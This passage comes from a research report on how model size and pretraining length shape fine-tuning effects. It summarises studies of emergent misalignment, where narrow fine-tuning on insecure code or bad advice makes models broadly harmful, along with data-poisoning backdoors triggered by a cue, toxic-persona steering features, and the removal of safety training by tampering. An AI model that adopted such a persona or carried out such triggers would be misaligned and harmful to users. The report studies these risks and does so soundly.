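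*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports a related result, but it measures whether small disturbances during fine-tuning lead a model to a different solution. Longer pretraining made small vision models more stable but could make OLMo and MultiBERT (a set of BERT models with saved checkpoints) less stable.

### Studies that vary tokens and parameters separately

The clearest experiment of this kind involves quantization. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, pretrained models with 30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounded their weights. At every size, more tokens meant more damage. At a fixed token count, larger models suffered less. They fitted the rise in loss as

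damage = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of tokens, N the number of parameters, P the precision in bits, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The exponents a and b came out similar, so damage depends roughly on tokens per parameter. If both were 0.5, quadrupling the parameters would halve the damage, but quadrupling parameters and tokens together would leave it unchanged.

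This is the best available case for a real benefit of size, but the benefit would disappear if a developer increased pretraining tokens and parameters together. It also may not carry over to fine-tuning, because rounding errors, unlike fine-tuning updates, aren't directed at a task. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) similarly reports that error grew with the number of pretraining tokens in models of 74 to 595 million parameters that used 4-bit numbers during pretraining.

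Watts and colleagues compared fine-tuning in models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters, all pretrained on about 800 tokens per parameter. Sharpness-aware pretraining helped at least as much in the two larger models as in the smallest. This suggests that standard pretraining leaves larger models no less fragile when the number of tokens grows in proportion to parameters. It is weak evidence about large models, since the biggest had only 150 million parameters. The studies by Springer, Kumar and Watts also share authors, so they are weaker evidence than three independent replications would be.

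Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, worked at more realistic sizes. They pretrained models of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters on 10 to 320 billion tokens, and completed the learning-rate schedule in every run. They then gave 1B and 4B models the same extra mathematics text, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These scores are the share of mathematics problems that the majority of 16 answers got right after all the training:

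| Pretraining tokens | 1B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| 160 billion | 22.5% | 34.8% |

The larger model had no advantage after 80 billion pretraining tokens (20 per parameter) but a large one after 160 billion. A study that used only one token count could therefore find a strong size effect or none, depending on the count. On tasks outside mathematics, the 1B model's score fell from 31.6% to 29.9% when pretraining went from 160 to 320 billion tokens, which may be a sign of overtraining at only 320 tokens per parameter. These are final scores, so they don't show how much either model changed internally.

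### Circuits also change during pretraining

Longer pretraining could also change which mechanisms fine-tuning can use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tracks this in ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. Unlike this report, it uses "reuse" to mean that the same components recur across different examples of one task, which does not show whether a mechanism survives fine-tuning.

The researchers extracted a separate circuit for each of 500 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of the model's 272 attention heads and MLP blocks, or about 27 components. They listed the components that appeared in at least 95% of the circuits. If 5 of a prompt's 27 components are on that list, its reuse is 5/27, or 19%.

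| Stage of pretraining | Reuse across examples |
|---|---|
| First 32 billion tokens | 44–67%, depending on the task |
| From about 400 billion to 4 trillion tokens, addition | 7–19% |
| Same period, working out who receives something | 19–26% |
| Same period, copying a color from the prompt | 0–15% |
| After the final curated text, copying a color | 30–33% |
| After the final curated text, working out who receives something | 7% |

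Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For most of pretraining, the model performed near chance on several of these tasks, including addition and color copying, and a circuit extracted for a task the model can't do consists mostly of generic components. The decline therefore doesn't mean that the model lost its mechanisms. Across the five other models in the study, removing one task's components damaged unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself, which also suggests that the extracted components are mostly generic.

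If only a few components of the base circuit recur from prompt to prompt, two extractions from the same model may overlap little, so testers have to calculate the noise correction described earlier separately for each checkpoint.

### A grid experiment with public models

The models from Qi and colleagues suit a grid of model size against pretraining token count because they share one architecture and one source of pretraining text, and each finished its learning-rate schedule. The table shows tokens per parameter for each combination of size and token count, omitting those below 20.

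| Size | 10 billion tokens | 20 billion | 40 billion | 80 billion | 160 billion | 320 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| 1B | – | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| 4B | – | – | – | 20 | 40 | 80 |

Reading down a column compares model sizes at equal pretraining tokens, and reading along a row shows the effect of tokens at a fixed size. Models with the same number, such as the three at 80, can be compared at equal tokens per parameter.

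The experiment would run as follows:

1. Add random noise to each base model, scaled to its layers' typical weights before pretraining, and record the rise in loss on pretraining text. This needs no training and gives an early estimate of sensitivity.
2. Fine-tune all 14 models on the same data for equal steps, at five learning rates and with three seeds. This takes 210 runs per dataset.
3. Measure weight drift, representation drift, improvement on the new task and forgetting, meaning the rise in loss on pretraining text.
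4. For each measure, fit log(change) = a + b × log(parameters) + c × log(tokens).

Here b is the effect of parameter count at a fixed number of pretraining tokens, and c is the effect of pretraining tokens at a fixed parameter count. Invented amounts of forgetting for four of the models are enough to show the possible outcomes.

| Explanation | 1B, 80 billion tokens | 4B, 80 billion | 1B, 320 billion | 4B, 320 billion |
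|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only size matters | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Only tokens matter, and they do harm | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Only tokens per parameter matter | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Only tokens matter, and they help | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first row would support the common belief. The third would support it only for models with equal token counts, and would imply no gain from scaling size and token count together. The fourth would mean that the effect commonly attributed to size comes from longer pretraining. Comparing only the first and last models, as a study of two off-the-shelf models might, would show no difference in the third row and a halving in the first and fourth.

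Weight drift could also stay flat across a row while forgetting rises, which would repeat the result of Springer and colleagues at a larger size. The tester could then add Billa's equal-step control to see whether the forgetting persists when every layer's updates have the same relative size.

Longer runs in this grid still spend more steps at low learning rates, so c would mix that effect with the effect of tokens. The grid's ratios also stop at 640, well short of the 2,300 or so at which OLMo-1B began to get worse. OLMo 2 could extend the range, since the 1B model at 4 trillion tokens and the 7B at 3.9 trillion give a comparison at nearly equal tokens. For nearly equal ratios, the tester could use the 1B model at 399 billion tokens (about 400 per parameter) and the 7B at 3.05 trillion (about 440). This second pair is a less controlled comparison, because the 1B checkpoint comes from a tenth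 of the way through its run and the 7B from more than three-quarters, so their learning rates may differ. The same grid could be used to test elasticity, which may also depend on the amount of pretraining data.

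## Testing whether narrow fine-tuning spreads further in larger models

If fine-tuning adjusts a mechanism that a model uses for many things, the effects should also appear on tasks unlike those in the training data. Broad effects from narrow training are indirect evidence of mechanism reuse, and a tester can measure them without looking inside the model. Some studies find that narrow training spreads further in larger models, but the clearest cases are models with about 200 billion parameters or more, and results for smaller models are mixed. Larger models also seem to learn bad behavior more readily when only a small share of the training examples are bad, which makes it hard to argue that they are simply harder to change.

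### Why spread can point to reuse

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, on insecure code. The model started giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with training data on other subjects. After they trained GPT-4o on bad car-maintenance advice, they asked it for ways to make money quickly, and its suggestions included robbing a bank.

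If a model already had an internal pattern for a reckless or malicious speaker, strengthening that pattern would make bad car-maintenance advice more likely. It would also change the model's answers on subjects the car advice doesn't cover, such as robbing banks.

Apparent spread can also have other causes. Fine-tuning may weaken earlier safety training, so that almost any new data makes the model a little worse. A test question may be closer to the training subject than it looks, or a judge may mistake a confused answer for a harmful one. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore counts an answer as spread only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, also train a control model on good answers to the same prompts. Their controls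 showed almost no misalignment, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning itself explains their results.

### Misalignment rates at different sizes

Misalignment rates depend heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues reported a rate of 20% on eight questions they had picked after seeing the results, but 6% on the 48 they had registered in advance.

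Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models in 2025, starting at 0.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues' finding that a 14-billion-parameter model can give 40% misaligned answers while 99% of its answers are coherent. But *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports rates below 10% for Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models trained on bad advice about extreme sports. Turner and colleagues also found that, in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, insecure code caused misalignment only in the versions specialized for coding. Misalignment at these sizes can therefore depend heavily on model family and training data.

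Schreiber and Goldstein cite two other size comparisons, which point in opposite directions. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0–9% for the 8B version. In a set of models from 1 to 32 billion parameters, larger models tended to be less misaligned, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Their own study covers the widest range of sizes. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o and of 12 open models, which had 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and a second copy of each on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 sentence openings, such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would", and a judge model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure copy scored than the secure one, averaged over two random seeds for the open models.

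| Family | Base models | Models tuned as assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 30B: 0.67 | 4B: 0.00; 30B: 0.27; 235B: 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | 8B: 0.07 (one seed); 70B: 1.53 | 8B: 0.20; 70B: −0.02 |
| GPT-OSS | – | 20B: −0.97; 120B: 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B: 1.82 | 671B: 3.74 |
| GPT-4o | – | about 200B (estimate): 2.38 |

Across the 13 models, the correlation between size and the gap was 0.67. Only two open models, Qwen3-235B and the DeepSeek assistant, had a significant gap with both seeds. Among the nine models below about 200 billion parameters, the correlation was only about 0.3, which could easily be chance. The result therefore looks more like a threshold than a steady trend.

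Even the threshold is uncertain, because models of the same size can differ by as much as models of very different sizes. The two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters, but one has twice the gap of the other. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model had a gap of about 1.5 points, and the assistant had none. The two seeds for the DeepSeek assistant gave 3.06 and 4.42. The measure of size is also debatable. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all parameters, but several of these models use only some of them for any given token, and counting only the active ones would rank the models differently.

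### The stage of training matters

A bigger problem is that the models may have been at different stages of learning when training ended. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and found that most models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. The DeepSeek assistant had learned 93–100% of the task by step 8 of about 40, and became misaligned only after that. If the smaller models learned the task later, they had fewer steps left after learning it, so comparing the models after the same number of steps would exaggerate the effect of size. This is plausible, since larger models pretrained on the same text reached their lowest loss in fewer passes over the data.

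The learning rate can also change the result as much as size does. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, the gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the training task. They set each open model's rate by a rule of thumb, so differences in rate may explain some of the differences between sizes.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that misalignment usually rose as training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and none gave clearly better alignment at the same or lower training loss. Comparing model sizes at a single stopping point is therefore risky, so the tester should plot misalignment against progress on the training task, as with drift.

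Schreiber and Goldstein repeated their experiment with reckless medical advice, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. This is weaker evidence of spread than it seems, because many of their test sentences are about harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of the training. All 12 models got worse on these sentences. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, is further from medical advice. Seven of the 12 models got worse on it, and the correlation with size was 0.72.

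Fine-tuned models can differ in the kind of misalignment they show as well as the amount. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with the same settings and measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior on 3,202 test items. They removed any items that shared a subject with the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so a comparison of model sizes that reports only the overall rate may miss part of what changed. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so small differences between models may be chance.

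### Separating spread from garbled answers

Most studies count an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent. This is sensible, but it can make small models look safer than they are. Suppose that fine-tuning leaves a small model incoherent on 40% of its answers and misaligned on 12%, and leaves a large model fully coherent and misaligned on 20%. Among coherent answers alone, both models are misaligned 20% of the time. The corrected rate is

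misaligned share of coherent answers = misaligned share of all answers ÷ (1 − incoherent share)

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) published both figures needed in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful advice in three subjects, and the table shows the misalignment rate before and after the correction.

| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
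|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% → 22.6% | 21.3% → 23.1% | 26.7% → 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% → 24.8% | 23.8% → 26.8% | 27.1% → 33.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% → 29.6% | 16.7% → 19.1% | 18.8% → 22.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% → 37.0% | 25.4% → 27.4% | 27.1% → 28.1% |

Before the correction, the 27B model had the highest rate in every subject, tying with Llama on security. After it, the 27B model still leads clearly on medical advice and very slightly on legal advice, but it falls to third on security because only 3.8% of its answers after security training were incoherent, compared with 17.9% for Llama and Qwen. Each figure comes from 240 answers to eight questions, so differences of a few points may be chance. The four models also come from three families and include two Gemma generations.

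The correction assumes that the garbled answers would have been misaligned as often as the coherent ones, which nobody can check. Testers should therefore report the shares of misaligned, incoherent and refused answers separately, for both the fine-tuned model and the control. The cutoff for incoherence also affects the result. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of human-written answers, misalignment and incoherence rose together. Once they excluded checkpoints that gave too many incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset.

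### What narrow training turns up

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment is a form of mechanism reuse. Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining text, so its features describe patterns that the model is likely to have learned before fine-tuning. They then worked as follows:

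1. Run the model on the same 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.
2. Rank about 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations and see whether its answers become misaligned.
4. Subtract it from the misaligned models and see whether their answers improve.

The strongest of these features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was more active in every misaligned model they tested than in any aligned one. They propose that a model learns many such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens one because this makes the bad training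 answers more likely. In their account, the change spreads because the character also affects behavior on many other subjects.

Reinforcement learning experiments provide further support. Rewarding bad advice also made OpenAI's o3-mini broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because the model already had a representation of misaligned behavior that training could easily activate.

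Soligo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a simpler method. They took a misaligned model's average activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted its average over its aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many other misaligned models made them better aligned. As with the shift adapters described earlier, one fixed direction produced a broad change in behavior.

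Steering can also cause misalignment in open models. Vetter and colleagues tested about 30 hand-picked features per model, and a fifth of them caused misalignment when strengthened, while randomly chosen features almost never did. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature linked to attempts to bypass safety rules made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features had weaker effects in the 7B and 8B models, but each model had a different autoencoder, so this is not a fair test of the effect of model size.

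The same attention heads also seem to be involved after training on different subjects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how strongly they pushed the activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, whereas two random sets of five would share fewer than 0.1 heads on average. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model.

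| Training subject | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

So a large part of the misalignment passes through a few heads, and restoring them did not reduce coherence. This is good evidence for a shared route, but only in one small model and on nine test questions. It also doesn't show what those heads did before fine-tuning, which we would need to know to claim that fine-tuning reused them.

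### How general is the shared mechanism?

Misalignment now appears to involve more than one direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment directions from models trained on different kinds of data. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Rewriting a dataset from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping its content reduced misalignment by about half on average. Haseeb and Tahir's three datasets all consist of advice, so the shared heads they found may partly reflect the shared format.

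Li, Dai and colleagues also measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt, using the model's activations before fine-tuning. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A prompt telling the model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that activations recorded before fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in later alignment scores across test questions. Existing representations therefore influence where the change spreads, as mechanism reuse predicts, but training does not simply make the model adopt one character on every subject.

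OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also makes some features less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of them makes the models better aligned. Part of the spread may therefore come from losing the assistant's usual behavior, which a search only for features that become more active would miss.

None of these studies tests whether the shared mechanism is more general in larger models, but the distance result suggests a way to do so. For each model size in one family, a test could rank the same prompts by their distance from the training data and plot misalignment against rank. Ranks are better than raw distances because models of different widths may spread their activations differently. If larger models reuse more general mechanisms, their misalignment should fall more slowly with distance when models are compared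 at equal progress on the training task. If larger models are more misaligned only on nearby prompts, they have learned the narrow behavior better without spreading it further. The family should extend beyond 200 billion parameters if possible, because the effect may not appear below that size. Qwen3 has models both above and below it.

### Spread from harmless data

Harmless data can also cause broad misalignment, so a high rate of misalignment after training on bad data doesn't always show that the data's badness caused it. The 2026 position paper fine-tuned models on unusual preferences about art and music, and on crude toilet humor. Of the models' coherent answers to unrelated questions, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively were misaligned, about the same as the 4.0% that another study found after training on insecure code. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions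 from a public forum, the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, and the lowest-voted answers caused more.

Good behavior can spread too. After insecure code had made a GPT-4o model misaligned, Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, although it was unrelated to code. No one seems to have compared how far harmless training spreads in models of different sizes from the same family. That would help show whether larger models generalize all training more broadly or mainly harmful training.

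### Learning from a small share of bad data

The evidence for a size trend is stronger for how fast a model learns a behavior than for how far the behavior spreads. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each. Up to 2% of the examples taught something harmful. They used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data for every model and compared sizes within each family, which removes most of the problems in the comparisons of emergent misalignment.

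They scored each behavior from 0 to 1 and recorded how much the score rose during fine-tuning. The table shows the extra rise for a model ten times as large, assuming their regression used natural logarithms.

| Behavior learned | Extra rise for a tenfold larger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in response to a trigger | 0.06 | 0.129 |

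On average, larger models learned more from the same bad examples, though the trend for one of the three behaviors could be chance. In Google's Gemma 2, larger versions probably learned less, but this may be because its 2B version was more vulnerable than other models of similar size. Without Gemma 2, the trend at the end of training was statistically significant for all three behaviors.

Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations. Larger models may learn everything from fewer examples, or their safety training may be easier to remove. A tester would tell these apart by comparing how fast models of each size learn harmless behavior from the same small number of examples.

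Earlier work mostly found the same pattern. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) compared versions of one model with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. After training on the same 100 bad examples, the 3-billion version misclassified texts more than twice as often as the smallest. Larger models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate. In a second experiment, though, the largest version was less affected than the smaller ones, as Bowen and colleagues note.

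Pretraining seems to be different, because larger models were not noticeably easier to influence with the same number of bad documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) covers models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with larger models pretrained on more text. About 250 bad documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

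Broad misalignment appears to need a much larger share of bad data than a narrow behavior does. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment in GPT-4o when 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was more active at 5% bad data, before the behavioral test detected any misalignment. Comparing model sizes by behavior alone could therefore miss an early internal change. Wang and colleagues tested this in only one model, so we don't know whether the change appears earlier in larger ones.

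### Representations can shift during a conversation

The content of a conversation can also change a model's representations without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in Google's Gemma 3 models (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*). They found a direction in the activations that separates true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. For each question, they calculated a margin by subtracting the false answer's position along this direction from the true answer's. The margin is positive when the activations still separate true from false answers in the usual way, and negative when the order has flipped.

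They then replayed prewritten conversations in which the model takes on an odd role. In one, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In the 27B model, the margin for questions about chakras became negative, and accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%. Accuracy on questions about general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The 12B model changed similarly but somewhat less, and the 4B model showed little reliable change.

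The larger models' representations changed more during the conversation, even though the weights stayed the same. This counts against the idea that larger models are simply harder to change. A larger model may have more roles for a conversation to bring out, so a greater ability to reuse what it knows could make it easier to change.

The evidence for a size trend is still thin. It comes from one model family, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that the 4B model may be worse at processing long contexts. Qwen3 14B also flipped in a simpler test where the prompt told it to give opposite answers, but the researchers couldn't test it on the longer conversations because it got many of the questions wrong from the start. A tester who measures representation drift needs to put exactly the same text before each probe question in the base and fine-tuned models, and to repeat the test with and without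 a conversation. Otherwise, a larger model's stronger response to context could look like an effect of fine-tuning.

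## Judging whether alignment training becomes more robust or easier to remove with scale

If larger models do change less when fine-tuned, their alignment training could be harder or easier to undo, and the evidence so far is inconclusive. The best-known finding is that larger models return to their pretrained behavior more readily, but it comes from three sizes of one model family, and the later training in those tests directly opposed the alignment training. The few comparisons of model sizes after harmless later training show small or inconsistent differences.

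### Two arguments from one premise

Both arguments start from mechanism reuse. The argument that alignment lasts goes as follows:

1. A larger base model has learned more general mechanisms, including some that represent harm and honesty.
2. Alignment training produces good behavior by connecting it to those mechanisms.
3. Later training leaves general mechanisms alone, because many other tasks depend on them.
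4. Good behavior therefore lasts longer in larger models.

The argument that alignment is easy to remove has nearly the same first step:

1. A larger base model has learned more mechanisms, for bad behavior as well as good.
2. Alignment training mostly changes which of them are active.
3. A change that took little training to make takes little training to undo.
4. Good behavior is therefore easier to remove from larger models.

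Both arguments are weakest at their third step. In the first, later training could leave the mechanism intact but break its connection to refusal, so that the model still recognizes a harmful request but answers it anyway. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes lost refusals to a fragile link of this kind near the model's output. In the second, a short path back to the old behavior matters only if later training pushes the model along it, and training on recipes, for example, may never do so.

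There is some evidence for each argument at a fixed model size. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), models that had learned safe behavior during pretraining complied with harmful requests only marginally more often after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Models that had learned it only during instruction tuning lost much more of that behavior. Deeply learned behavior seems to last, but this experiment varied when the models learned it and did not test whether larger models learn it more deeply. The thin "wrappers" that Jain and colleagues found in small models are consistent with the second argument.

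### Two tests that can disagree

The two arguments are easier to judge with two separate tests. **Survival** is how much of a trained behavior remains after fine-tuning on something unrelated:

survival = (score after unrelated training − base model's score) / (score before it − base model's score)

If a base model refuses 20% of harmful requests, its aligned version refuses 95%, and the aligned version refuses 80% after training on mathematics, survival is (80 − 20)/(95 − 20), or 0.8. **Reversion** is the number of examples of the opposite behavior needed to bring the score halfway back to the base model's. In this case, the halfway point is 57.5%.

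A model's refusals can survive unrelated training yet be easy to remove deliberately, or the reverse. If refusals depend on a single internal mechanism that mathematics doesn't use, they will survive mathematics training, but a few examples targeting that mechanism could disable it. If refusals depend on many components that also have other functions, almost any training will disturb them a little, but reversing them completely could take a lot of data.

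*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had extra training to protect its safeguards. The extra training helped preserve them during harmless fine-tuning but gave no protection against deliberate tampering. The paper scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. After harmless fine-tuning, the version with extra training averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version. After deliberate tampering, both averaged 0.85.

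### The compression argument for elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced elasticity, the tendency of an aligned model to return to its pretrained behavior, and derived it from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely tokens get short codes, and the average code length equals the training loss. Ji and colleagues therefore treat a language model as one compressor for three datasets: the pretraining data, the alignment data and a small dataset added later. Because the compressor has limited capacity, it saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset well.

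Their theorem compares how quickly the fit to each of the first two datasets changes as the third one grows:

rate of change for alignment data ≈ constant × k × rate of change for pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. With a trillion pretraining tokens and a billion alignment tokens, k is 1,000, so the model's fit to the alignment data changes on the order of a thousand times faster than its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The alignment data is the softer spring, which stretches much further under the same pull.

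The derivation reduces text to two kinds of token, treats the datasets as independent, and assumes they all have the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation. A bigger problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, each weighted by its size, whereas real models see the alignment data after pretraining. With k at 1,000, alignment data would make up about 0.1% of the mixture and would barely affect the model, but real alignment training changes behavior a great deal.

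Ji and colleagues also interpret the direction of the change in a way that conflicts with their own definition. They normalize the compression rate by subtracting it from a constant, so a higher normalized value should mean shorter codes and a better fit. Yet their theorem derives a rise for both datasets, and they call it deterioration. The argument may still explain why a model's fit to a small dataset changes more easily, but it doesn't establish that the fit gets worse.

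The ratio between the two rates doesn't depend on parameter count. Ji and colleagues assume that larger models can represent longer stretches of text, but this length doesn't appear in the result. The theory therefore predicts more elasticity with more pretraining data per unit of alignment data, and only experiments can show whether size alone has an effect.

### What the elasticity experiments found

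Ji and colleagues split elasticity into two effects. The first, **resistance**, means that a pretrained model is easier to move back towards its starting point than away from it. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on three datasets and saved copies of each model at three points. They then trained earlier copies on the outputs of later ones, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier outputs gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

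This could be a pull towards pretraining, or the outputs of the earlier copies might be easier to predict. Measuring each copy's loss on its own outputs would help distinguish these explanations. The published losses allow a size comparison that Ji and colleagues didn't make. The gap between forward and backward training was wider for the 7B Llama-2 model in five of the nine pairings and for the 13B model in the other four, so resistance showed no clear trend with size.

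The second effect is **rebound**, in which models with more alignment training lose the trained behavior faster when fine-tuned on opposing data. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, either writing positive film reviews or answering safely, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behavior showed it more at first, but then dropped quickly and leveled off lower.

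They repeated this with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger the model, the steeper the first drop and the flatter the later decline. The pattern also held when they used preference training for the second stage, and when they taught the negative behavior before the positive one.

Faster learning would explain these results about as well as a pull towards pretraining. The opposing examples teach the opposite behavior, so a model that learns quickly from any data will also lose the trained behavior quickly. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally do learn more from the same few bad examples. The reversed experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, because a fast learner would change quickly in both directions. The Qwen comparison also didn't hold the number of pretraining tokens equal across model sizes.

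Ji and colleagues tested pretraining volume separately, using checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. Rebound grew with the token count, as the theory predicts. Parameter count can't explain this, since every checkpoint was the same size. But longer pretraining also makes models more sensitive to any change in their weights, and that alone could produce a steeper drop.

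Ji and colleagues write in their abstract that elasticity "positively correlates with the increased model size", but their evidence for that trend ends at 7 billion parameters. In an appendix, they also test Qwen1.5 72B, on film reviews only. They describe the result as showing that elasticity is present at 72 billion parameters, and they conclude that its presence doesn't depend on size. They don't report that it is stronger there than at 7 billion, and in their limitations section they leave for future work a quantitative analysis of "whether elasticity intensifies as model parameters increase".

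Later papers have often adopted the idea. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), for example, extends it to individual training examples and argues that the examples furthest from the aligned model's predictions contribute most to reversion.

### A later account of the pull back

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation of rebound. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the training answers and lowers the probability of whatever the model currently says. If the model mostly gives aligned answers, most of what gets pushed down is aligned. In the simplest version of their theory, this push is proportional to

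rebound = −a × P₊ + (1 − a) × P₋

where *a* is the probability that the model's answer will be aligned. P₊ measures how concentrated the aligned answers are, from near 0 when they vary widely to 1 when they are always the same, and P₋ does so for the other answers.

Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and P₋ is 0.1. If its aligned answers are repetitive, with P₊ at 0.5, the rebound is −0.44. If they are as varied as its other answers, with P₊ at 0.1, the rebound is −0.08. Repetitive alignment data should therefore produce a stronger rebound. The formula doesn't include parameter count or the amount of pretraining data, but the full theory includes a kernel that could differ between models, similar to the one in the theory of wide networks.

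The experiments mostly fit the theory. Huang and colleagues gave base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B basic instruction training. They then taught the Llama and Gemma models safe answers from four datasets, ranging from one fixed template to varied styles. Models trained on the narrower data lost their safety faster during later fine-tuning, even on general instructions unrelated to safety. Comparisons between released models of different sizes therefore also reflect how varied their alignment data was.

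Two other results complicate the spring analogy. Models fell back to their baseline quickly however long the first stage of training had lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues had found a faster fall after more alignment training. Huang and colleagues then retrained the models on the first-stage data, and those with longer earlier training relearned it faster, even from about the same starting score. The earlier training had left a trace that no longer showed in the models' behavior, which a simple pull towards pretraining doesn't explain. The study didn't compare model sizes within a family.

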